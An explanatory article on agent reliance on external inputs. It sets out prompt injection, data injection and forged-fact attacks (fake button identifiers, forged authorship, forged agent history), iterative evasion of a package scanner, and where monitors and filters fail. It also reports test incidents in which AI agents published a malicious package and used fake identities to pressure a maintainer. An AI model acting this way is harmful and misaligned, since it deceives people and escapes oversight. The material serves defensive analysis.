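# Relying on external inputs when other capable AI systems may be hostile

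## External inputs, reliance and assurance

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and acting on what they return. It is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Agents search the web, answer email, write and run software, and hand work to one another, and in doing so they take in much material that neither their makers nor their users wrote. Some of it is wrong. Some of it may come from another AI system, at least as capable as the agent, whose operator wants the agent to act against its principal (the person or organisation it works for). How far an agent should rely on such material, and on what evidence, is a question for computer security, probability, decision theory and the philosophy of trust.

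### Agents and tool calls

The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from Twitter users. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's parts: a language model, a system prompt that sets out the agent's role, a set of tools described in ordinary language, and scaffolding, which is conventional software that carries messages between the model and the tools.

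A model needs scaffolding because it cannot open a web page or run a command itself. Suppose a user asks a coding agent which version of a library a project uses. The scaffolding sends the model one long text with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's question. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool, such as one that reads files, and supplies its arguments, in this case the file's path. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the file's contents to the text and sends it all back to the model, which completes one tool call. The model then either requests another tool or gives its final answer, which ends the loop.

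Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this division of labour as a contract between the developer's application and the model. It also describes a variant in which Anthropic runs the tool on its own servers. Web search works this way, and its results normally reach the model before the developer's application can inspect them.

### Why the model has no barrier between instructions and data

Everything an agent learns about the world during a task arrives in the same stream of text as its instructions. Older software faced a similar problem and mostly solved it. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and attackers found they could get a database to run a command by typing it into a web form, for example in the name field. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never interprets the data as a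 command.

Language models have no counterpart to the parameterised query. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this process doesn't distinguish between instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever solve this problem the way programmers solved it for SQL.

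Developers try to keep models from treating web text as instructions by putting it between delimiters, labelling it as untrusted, and training models to prioritize the system prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practice, but not a hard boundary. One reason, according to Schneier and Raghavan's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), is that attackers can write delimiters too. Training makes a model less likely to obey an instruction embedded in a web page, but no built-in mechanism prevents it from doing so.

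Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. Take the vector of numbers *Z* by which the model represents some piece of text, and ask an ideal observer who sees only *Z* to guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted origin. If the two origins are equally likely beforehand, the observer's smallest possible error rate is

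$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\bigr)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions of *Z* coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The error vanishes only when there is no overlap. For single tokens at the point of entry the overlap is certain, since the word "delete" gets the same vector whether a user typed it or a stranger's web page contained it. For the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in the context, the paper assumes an overlap and does not prove one. An error rate above zero may also be very small. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, within its assumptions, and leaves open how often real models fail. It also leaves out designs in which something outside the model decides which actions go ahead.

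### Kinds of external input

An external input is anything an agent receives from outside its own model and its principal's instructions. Its source is whoever or whatever produced it or could have altered it. For a web page that means the author, but also the company that hosts the page and anybody who can post a comment on it. Five kinds come up repeatedly:

- Retrieved text, such as a news article that an agent fetches in order to summarise it.
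- Tool results. An email tool, for example, returns a list of messages in which the mail service filled in the sender's address and the sender wrote everything in the body.
- Tool descriptions. These enter the model's context before the agent has called anything, as *SPA* (2026) notes, so a crafted description can steer the agent towards the wrong tool from the start. Schneier and Raghavan give the case of a tool that claims to submit a database query and in fact copies the database out to an attacker.
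- Installed software, such as a package of ready-made code. It differs from the other kinds in that it can do its damage when it runs, whether or not the model has read a line of it.
- Messages from other agents, for instance the report of a second agent to which the first delegated part of a job. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, warn that in systems of many agents one bad return can cascade through the rest.

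Whether an input is suspect depends on who could have written it, even if the tool that fetched it works correctly. For an email assistant, Sequeira and colleagues class the function that lists the user's own contacts as trusted and the function that reads incoming mail as untrusted, because any stranger can send mail.

### Trust, belief, reliance and assurance

People often say that an agent "trusts" a web page. The word covers at least four things, and when a source may be hostile, some of them can be true without the others.

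To trust a source is to depend on it without checking everything it supplies, expecting it to be able and willing to do what one needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust gives competence and willingness as clear conditions of being trustworthy, and adds that whoever trusts must accept some vulnerability. Philosophers disagree about what else trust involves. The entry reports Annette Baier's view that trust can end in betrayal, whereas mere reliance can end only in disappointment. On this view, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves open whether monitoring beyond some threshold rules out trust. An agent's designer does not need to settle this dispute, because the practical question is how much discretion the agent leaves to the source.

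Belief is an attitude to a claim, and it comes in degrees. Here, an AI system believes a claim if it treats the claim as probably true when it plans, whether or not it has an inner life. An agent can trust a source in general and still disbelieve one of its claims, such as when an honest colleague misremembers a date.

An agent relies on an input when it acts on it and the outcome would be worse if the input were false or harmful. For example, an agent that pays an invoice relies on the account number printed there, even if it never considered whether the number was right.

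Assurance is justified confidence, based on stated evidence, that relying on an input will not cause a given harm. This is close to a definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds. Assurance always concerns a particular harm, so evidence that a program will not crash is not evidence that it will leave the user's passwords alone. Another definition in the same glossary requires both protection against unintentional errors and resistance to deliberate penetration. A source can meet the first requirement and fail the second, because being hostile is different from being faulty.

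Two cases show why the four need separate names. In the first, an agent needs two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and a competitor's system offers 83 and 97. The agent has good reason to distrust the competitor, so it multiplies the numbers, gets 8,051, and uses them. The agent relies on the input, believes the claim and has about as much assurance as anyone could want, without trusting the source. But the assurance covers only what the agent checked. If the same message included a link to a program for factoring larger numbers, the multiplication would be no evidence about the program.

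In the second case, by contrast, the agent believes a claim but declines to rely on it. An email, apparently from a regular supplier, announces a new bank account. The agent judges that the message is probably genuine, since companies do change banks, but holds the payment until somebody has telephoned the supplier on the number already on file. This is consistent, because how much assurance an action needs depends on the stakes. Shi and colleagues make a similar separation in their account of agents, in which a system forms beliefs, then an intention, and a separate decision then determines whether it has permission to act, so permission can be refused without any change in the belief.

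Reliance can also occur without any of the other three. Nothing in the tool loop prevents an agent that is setting up a program from running the commands in the first guide it finds, with no opinion of the author, no estimate of whether the guide is correct and no evidence either way.

### Giving orders and misinforming

An external input can turn an agent against its principal in two ways. The better-known one is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text placed in an external input as if it were an instruction from its principal. Willison coined the term in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, as he recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs against a list of requirements, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. Some writers also use the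 term for attacks that users type in themselves, but here it means what the literature calls indirect prompt injection, a form of which NIST calls agent hijacking. An injected instruction has no authority, regardless of how the model responds to it. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) makes this explicit by formally defining success in terms of the user's original task and constraints, whatever the injected text demands.

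Prompt injection makes it harder to say when reliance begins. When the agent reads a claim about the supplier's bank account, it weighs the claim before deciding whether to act. An injected order can take effect as the agent reads it, before any weighing, so even reading an input carries some risk for a model that is susceptible to such orders.

The second way is data injection, in which an attacker places false facts in an external input to mislead an agent while it still pursues its assigned task. *SPA* gives the example of a transfer in which the input contains no instructions to the agent and the agent carries out exactly the steps the user intended, but the money goes to an account the attacker chose.

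*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols to distinguish injected orders from a narrow class of data injection. *I* is the agent's instructions, *D_T* is trusted data (such as the sender's address supplied by the mail service), *D_U* is untrusted data (such as the body of the email), and *D_A* is what the attacker adds, which can go only into *D_U*. An injected order succeeds if the model behaves roughly as if *D_A* were part of *I*. The paper's data injection attack succeeds if the model behaves as if *D_A* were part of *D_T*, for instance when the body of one email contains what looks like the start of a second email from a colleague. Data injection in the wider sense also includes plain lies that the model correctly attributes to a stranger but acts on anyway.

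Choi and colleagues tried both attacks on agents with state-of-the-art protection. Injected orders succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, and disguised data in up to 50%. The second figure is a worst case from the team that devised the attack. Still, the gap is wide enough that an agent's record of ignoring injected orders should give little reassurance that it will resist disguised data.

Some attacks are hard to classify as either prompt injection or data injection. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent finds a guide in a fake repository, and one of the steps downloads and runs the attacker's script. Kim and colleagues class this as data injection. It resembles prompt injection because the agent carries out an attacker's command,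 but the user told the agent to follow the guide. A workable test for data injection is whether the harm would remain if the agent treated all external text as claims and never as orders. In this case it would, because the guide amounts to a false claim about how to install the program, and the agent would still act on it to fulfil the user's request.

### The package example

The following example of such a decision uses invented numbers. A company's coding agent has a task that an unfamiliar package would do. The agent can install the package, or it can write the code itself, which would leave it no better or worse off. It can also send the package to an external scanner, an AI system run by another firm, which examines the code and labels it "safe" or "unsafe".

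| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Work saved by installing the package | $20 |
| Cost if the package is malicious | $20,000 |
| Share of such packages that are malicious | 1 in 100 |
| Safe packages that an honest scanner labels safe | 95% |
| Malicious packages that an honest scanner labels safe | 1% |

"Such packages" means packages that look to the agent just like this one before any scan. The agent has two external inputs, the package and the verdict. If it installs the package because of the verdict, it relies on both.

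The last two rows hold only if the scanner honestly reports what it finds, and the agent cannot see whether it does. The firm behind the scanner may have an interest in the package, or somebody may have tampered with the system, and the verdict would look the same as an honest one. If the scanner returns "safe", should the agent install the package? What would it have to know about the scanner, or do if it couldn't know that, to justify installing it?

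## Faulty sources and hostile sources

How much an agent can trust the scanner's "safe" label depends on what causes the wrong labels. A faulty source makes errors that don't depend on the agent's defences, while a hostile source chooses the error that does the most damage, often after observing the defence it has to get past. Two sources with the same error rate can therefore need very different precautions.

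### Average harm and chosen harm

Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the agent relies on an input *x*, given whatever checks it runs, and let *h*(*x*) be the harm if it does. A faulty source produces *x* with a probability *P*(*x*) that stays the same whatever the agent checks for. The expected harm is

$$H_{\text{faulty}} = \sum_{x} P(x)\,a(x)\,h(x)$$

A hostile source with full knowledge of the checks picks the most damaging input from the set *F* of all those it can produce, and the expected harm becomes

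$$H_{\text{hostile}} = \max_{x \in F}\; a(x)\,h(x)$$

Ordinary reliability testing estimates the average harm from bad inputs. It can completely miss the maximum harm, because the worst input may be one that no accident would produce. Teaching an agent to catch the most common mistakes lowers the average but may not lower the maximum. Real attackers rarely know the agent's checks perfectly, so the harm they cause is usually below the maximum.

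In the package example, an honest scanner labels 1% of malicious packages safe, but that rate assumes nobody has selected the packages for their ability to pass. An author could instead keep altering a malicious package and resubmitting it. If each version has an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of *n* versions passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 versions and 95% for 300. If the author can run the scanner privately and releases only versions that pass, every malicious package they release is labeled "safe", even though the scanner is honest and still catches 99% of the versions it sees.

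*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) traces the point back to Ken Thompson, who showed four decades ago that somebody could hide unwanted behaviour in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Dykstra calls gaps in people's understanding of their software "exploitable by construction, not only by accident", and adds that an attacker needs to work out only one path through a system, while the defender has to worry about all of it.

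### Borderline cases

Neither formula includes malice. The practical test is whether the errors would shift if the agent changed its checks. Some familiar sources are hard to classify as either faulty or hostile.

The same source can be hostile on one claim and merely fallible on another. For example, a sales agent describing its seller's product leaves out the drawbacks, and changes its pitch if buyers start asking about one of them. Because the errors adapt to the buyer's checks, the buyer's agent should treat the seller as hostile on quality and price. But the seller wants a sale and gains nothing from damage for its own sake, which limits how bad the errors it chooses are likely to be. The seller also has every reason to be accurate about how to place an order.

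Someone who optimises a page for search engines may never have thought about AI agents. The page's errors would then be unrelated to an agent's defences, except that many agents read whatever ranks highest. An agent that treats a high rank as a sign of quality is relying on a check that the page has been repeatedly adjusted to pass. Some site owners target AI assistants directly. When Google searched an archive of the web for injected instructions, it found sites with instructions for AI assistants to promote the owner's business, including one elaborate instruction that an automated marketing tool seems to have generated.

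A model trained to please is harder to classify, because it behaves like a hostile source towards some checks and like a faulty one towards others. Suppose its developers have people rate its answers and then reinforce whatever they rate highly. Training removes the wrong answers that raters notice but keeps those they like. Although nobody intended this, the remaining errors are the ones most likely to get past a human reader, or past another model that judges answers as the raters did. These errors stay the same once training stops, so a kind of check that the raters never applied, such as running the code instead of reading it, can catch them and will keep catching them until the next round of training.

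Finally, an honest peer can be compromised. A second agent may accurately report what it read, but an attacker may have written that text. The peer's good record is genuine but gives no protection, because the attacker chose the error and the peer only passed it on. The attacker therefore counts as one of the sources, even though the message came from a friendly agent. Before relying on such a report, an agent's designer needs to know who can write to the peer's inputs.

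### Agents that accept wrong results

Experiments can show how much the choice of error affects current agents. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models three tools, corrupted their output, and counted how often the false content reached the final answer.

With the first tool, web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions, choosing their own queries. The researchers assigned each question three false answers in advance, one plausible, one unrelated and one made up. When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated one was "11", the correct answer to another question in the set, and the made-up one was an invented person, Teslan Fengrave. Questions with numerical answers got absurd numbers instead of invented names. Another language model then rewrote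 the search results so that a false answer fitted into the surrounding text.

The second tool was a sub-agent, another AI system that summarises documents on request. The agents had to summarise scientific papers and nineteenth-century novels, and the sub-agent's five-sentence summaries contained a false claim that was either added or substituted for a main claim. The third tool ran computer code. The agents used it to solve 300 arithmetic problems, and the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor, reversing the sign in half of the problems.

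The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer used the false content, out of those in which a tool had returned it. A high rate alone doesn't show a mistake in judgement, because people give agents tools precisely to supply what the model doesn't know. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. Averaged over the 14 models, the results were:

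| Tool | Corruption | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible false answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Numbers off by a factor of 1.01 to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
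| Code | Numbers off by a factor of 2.01 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

A developer who tested these agents only with unrelated answers, such as a mixed-up database might return, would have found an adoption rate of 12.6%. Someone who wanted the agents to be wrong would have used plausible wrong answers, which the same agents adopted 68.0% of the time. The developer's test would also have ranked the models incorrectly. GPT-5.4-mini adopted fewer unrelated answers than Qwen3-235B-Think (8.4% against 11.7%) but more plausible ones (72.0% against 57.7%). Agents also adopted wrong numbers more often when the sign was right, so an opponent introducing arithmetic errors would keep the sign right.

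Some accidental errors are plausible. An out-of-date web page might name Scholz as the chancellor. So the comparison doesn't map neatly onto fault and attack. It supports the narrower claim that whether an agent adopts an error depends heavily on which error it meets, and that a rate measured on one mix of errors is a poor guide to the rate when someone chooses the errors.

The study had no adversary. Yang and colleagues fixed the false answers in advance, used the same ones for every model, and never revised one that failed, so a real opponent could have done better. But they also had more power than most opponents. They rewrote every search result that bore on the question and excluded any that still contained the right answer, whereas someone who writes a single web page has to compete with the other four results. The 68.0% is therefore not an attack success rate or a limit on one.

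Many of the 14 models were small or cheap, so the researchers also tested four stronger ones on 90 of the search questions. With plausible false answers, the adoption rates were 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6. These models did better than the average of the 14, but they still gave up correct answers 33.3% to 40.0% of the time (the override rate), with wide margins of error (13.6% to 54.5% for Sonnet 5). The test used only plausible answers, so it did not measure the gap between the two kinds of error for these models.

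The agents were no more careful on harder tasks. When seven models used a sub-agent's reading report to answer questions about long documents, a single false sentence in the report decided the final answer 94.7% of the time. In tasks that combined a looked-up fact with a calculation, accuracy fell from above 98% with correct tools to between 19.8% and 26.2% when both tools were wrong.

The agents often noticed that something was wrong but rarely told the user. Nearly every model called the code tool more often when it returned wrong numbers. When two Qwen models adopted a false result in the code runs, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 87.9% of cases and contained the correct value in at least 64.2%. Across search and code, the agents warned the user in 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content, or 1.5% excluding one model that warned unusually often. Calling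 a tool again is a reasonable response to a passing glitch, but it does little when a source returns the same false result every time.

Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results through further tool calls cut adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Search adoption was 70.3% when results were labelled as having low reliability and 74.9% when the label was "high". Such labels could be useful for a tool that can detect its own weaknesses, but a hostile source that could write its own label would write "high".

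### What AI adds to an attack

People attacked software and deceived one another long before AI agents existed. An attacker with a capable AI system has the same aims, but the system changes how much money and effort an attack takes.

An attack is worth attempting when the expected gain justifies the effort. In the package example, each altered version has a 1% chance of passing the scanner, so the author needs 100 versions on average. If a programmer takes a day over each, that is more than three months' work, and most would look for an easier target. If a model produces a version every five minutes, it takes a little over eight hours. The attack becomes practical even though the scanner is no worse than before. Google similarly expects more attacks that use injected instructions. Attackers used to find these exotic and difficult, and the AI systems they took over often failed to carry out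 the harmful action, but AI systems are now more capable and attackers are automating their work.

AI labour also lets an attacker tailor each attempt to its target. Yang and colleagues used one language model to rewrite search results to fit hundreds of false answers, and another to draft the false summaries. A person could have done either job, but could hardly do it for every agent that might ask a question. An attacker's system could similarly read a company's public code, work out which packages its agents are likely to look for, and write one to match.

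An AI system can keep up a friendly correspondence with thousands of victims for months, while a human fraudster can manage only a few. It can also pose as several people at once. A software maintainer who would ignore one pushy stranger may give way when a single system, posing as five users, requests the same change five times.

Refusals also help the attacker. The calculation above treated each version as an independent try with the same 1% chance, which understates the risk. Each rejection is evidence of what the scanner looks for, and a hostile system that can read the verdict can change the offending part of the package and keep the rest, which a faulty source never does.

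Agents are easier to target than people. Dykstra points out that manipulating a colleague takes social engineering, which companies recognise as an attack and train staff to resist. Anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can try to steer the agent. Human colleagues also tend to say when they are out of their depth, but Dykstra describes current AI systems as producing equally fluent text whether or not it has a sound basis.

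### Forged facts

Some damaging inputs are so specific that they would almost never occur by accident. For example, Choi and colleagues demonstrate three kinds of forgery in their data injection attacks, which pass off an attacker's text as trusted data.

One attack exploits the identifiers a browsing agent uses to tell the elements of a web page apart. A user asks the agent to summarize product reviews. One review contains text that looks to the model like a "read more" button but carries the identifier of the page's real "Buy Now" button. The agent clicks it and buys the product. The attack worked against Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

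Attackers can also forge authorship. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. The agent misreads a stranger's comment as two comments, the second from the maintainer, and runs the stranger's command on the developer's machine. Finally, attackers can forge the agent's own history. An attacker proposes a change to a project's code and includes in the description what looks like a record of the agent fetching and reading a harmless version. The agent concludes that it has already done the review and merges the real, malicious code. Both attacks worked against the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

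All three coding agents asked the user for approval before acting, but this offered little protection because their explanations were based on the forged facts, so the actions looked justified. Claude in Chrome asked for approval to click without identifying the element. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' reports, while the makers of Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out.

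A forgery's form affects how often it fools a model, much as plausibility did in the search experiment. In separate tests on six models from late 2025, forgeries that formed a complete record fooled the models in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts. Fragments that didn't fit together, which accidental corruption tends to produce, fooled them in 11.8% to 20.0%.

To compare existing protections, Choi and colleagues ran 108 forgeries against an agent built on GPT-5.2, adding one defence at a time:

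| Defence added to the agent | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Filter that scans incoming text for injected orders | 50.0% |
| Monitor that asks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan drawn up before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags on the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| Separate model, without tools, to read untrusted text | 25.0% |
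| The same design plus tracking of where data came from | 23.1% |
| Rules on which actions and arguments to allow | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking, including indirect influence | 0% |

The filter flagged about a third of injected orders and none of the forgeries, which contain no orders to flag. The monitor approved 94 of the 108 attacks and sent the other 14 to a human, only one of them for the right reason. It was checking for actions that depart from the user's request, and these attacks don't. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. The looser version's 23.1% is partly due to a software bug that the researchers found in it.

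The researchers knew the format of each tool's data and designed the attacks to exploit it, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail in use. But an opponent would do the same, and a developer might test these agents on garbled or outdated data for years without seeing one of these failures.

### Attacks on the public web

In April 2026 two companies published surveys of injected instructions on ordinary websites. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month, for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches came from articles about prompt injection, so Google's researchers had a model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, then checked the remainder by hand.

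Much of what was left was fairly harmless. Some site owners played pranks on AI assistants, some asked them to add useful context to their summaries, and others tried to keep them away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands meant to delete a reader's files, most of which looked like experiments by individual site owners. It repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute counts, so the increase may be from a very low base.

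The other survey, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* from the security company Forcepoint, describes ten injections on live sites, including one that tries to make an agent with payment access send $5,000. Sewani argues that templates shared between sites suggest organised tooling. Forcepoint sells protection against such attacks, and a couple of its ten cases could be jokes, such as a hidden request for a poem about corn. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two surveys and concludes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

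At least one reported attack had a commercial purpose. In March 2026, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 prompt injection techniques in use on the web, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. Their cases include what they believe is the first observed injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

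### Two incidents from tests

The most capable attacks on outsiders recorded in 2026 came from AI agents whose testers had given them hacking exercises. In both incidents below, the agents reached people and companies that had no part in the test.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model thought this was part of a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, routinely installs packages to test them for malware. The code took credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. The AI Incident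 Database (2026) notes that Anthropic did not date this incident but said the incidents it had identified went as far back as April.

The scanner's owners installed the package only because they distrusted it and wanted to check it. But a check that runs the code relies on the code staying within the test environment, and that reliance led to the damage here. The coding agent in the package example reads only the scanner's verdict and might not consider what happened to the scanner during the check.

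The second incident took place between 25 and 28 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created several fake online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

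AISI knows of no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison. The conditions were also unusual, since the testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the standard safety classifiers (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). Mitchell cites security specialists who took the case as a warning about approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

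It is uncertain how far the agent in AISI's test recognised that the maintainer was a real person, and Mythos 5 apparently thought its package was part of an exercise. Either way, the people on the receiving end faced an input that a capable system had designed to get past them. A hostile source is therefore defined by how the error is selected, regardless of the selector's state of mind.

### Is the threat still mostly experimental?

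One could reply that nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments. Researchers devised the forged facts, the overreliance study had no attacker, the two incidents began as tests, and the web surveys found mostly pranks. On this view, a developer should worry first about ordinary faults, which are common, and about hostile sources only once they become a practical problem.

This seems right for the average web page in early 2026. An agent that only summarises pages, and can't spend money or run code, probably encounters far more outdated facts than attacks, and an attacker has little to gain from attacking it.

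The surveys are weaker evidence about agents that can do more. Both teams searched for known phrases, so they would miss a forged author's name or a false bank account number. Careful attackers would avoid those phrases, so the surveys are bound to find mainly careless ones. Google says that its method may miss unusual cases, and the archive leaves out most social media. The surveys also record what was worth attempting against the agents of the time. When companies let agents install software and make payments, attacks become more profitable, and the old rate of attacks is no longer a guide to the new one. Dykstra lists software dependencies among the places where attackers had found a way in before agents existed, so the threat to an agent that installs packages isn't new.

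The incidents happened because testers set hacking tasks under permissive conditions, so they provide little evidence of how often criminals will try the same thing. But they show that models available in 2026 could carry out such attacks, and 15 real systems ran the package.

In the package example, the objection is about the share of packages that are malicious. If attacks are rare, 1 in 100 may be too high, and the company could look for evidence to justify a lower figure. But the scanner's 1% miss rate doesn't apply to any package whose author tested it against the scanner before publishing, however few such authors there are.

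## What passing a test shows about an opponent

Suppose the maker of the scanner in the package example tries it on 300 malicious packages, and it catches all of them. If the scanner's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record on *n* packages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is

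$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 packages the upper bound is 1%.

If a scanner passes all 300 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 1%. This means that a scanner with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the test. One miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean tests. Evidence of this kind can justify relying on a tool when the concern is ordinary faults.

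### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the scanner will be used on, that the tests are independent, and that nothing changes afterwards. An adversary can break all three assumptions.

An opponent that chooses what to send can break the assumption that inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Random tests will almost never hit a weakness that affects one package in a billion, but an opponent that finds the weakness can send such a package deliberately. The system under test may also behave differently in use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges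 that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The scanner in the example is also an AI system, so a company testing it would face the same difficulty.

Tests are not independent when they repeat the same attack. If 300 attacks consist of 30 ideas, each reworded ten times, and the rewordings succeed or fail together, then *n* is 30 and the bound is 10%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of test attacks may be the same attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

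Finally, both the input and the attacks can change after a test. A package's author can publish a harmless version, wait for it to pass, and add malicious code in an update. Tests also go out of date as attackers find new methods. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) notes that datasets for testing intrusion detection in the early 1990s stayed in use for over a decade, although they were obsolete within two years.

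### Repeated attempts

Even a low failure rate gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The same calculation gave the package's author a 63% chance of success with 100 versions and a 1% miss rate. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1%, the failure rate per attempt has to be about 0.01%, and a defender needs 30,000 clean tests instead of 300 to support that rate.

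Real attempts are neither independent nor random, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It underestimates an attacker who learns from refusals or reuses a method already found to work.

On the other hand, sending the same text repeatedly achieves little if the system reacts the same way each time, and a defender can stop the attempts by blocking an account after five failures. The formula also overestimates success when targets differ. Suppose half of a company's agents never fall for an attack and the other half fall for it 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent succeeds is 43%, not the 63% the formula predicts. This helps the defender only while the attacker can't tell the agents apart, because the chance rises to 87% against an agent from the weaker half.

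### Developers' figures by number of attempts

Some developers publish prompt injection success rates by number of attempts in the system cards they release with new models. The table shows figures for four Anthropic models, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

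| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

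In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than they would have if each attempt were independent. This suggests that almost every attack fails in some scenarios, while attacks succeed quickly in others. The attackers may also have had little left to learn, since Gray Swan, a security company, started with attacks it already considered very strong.

The newest figures are much better than those of a year earlier. On the same test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers.

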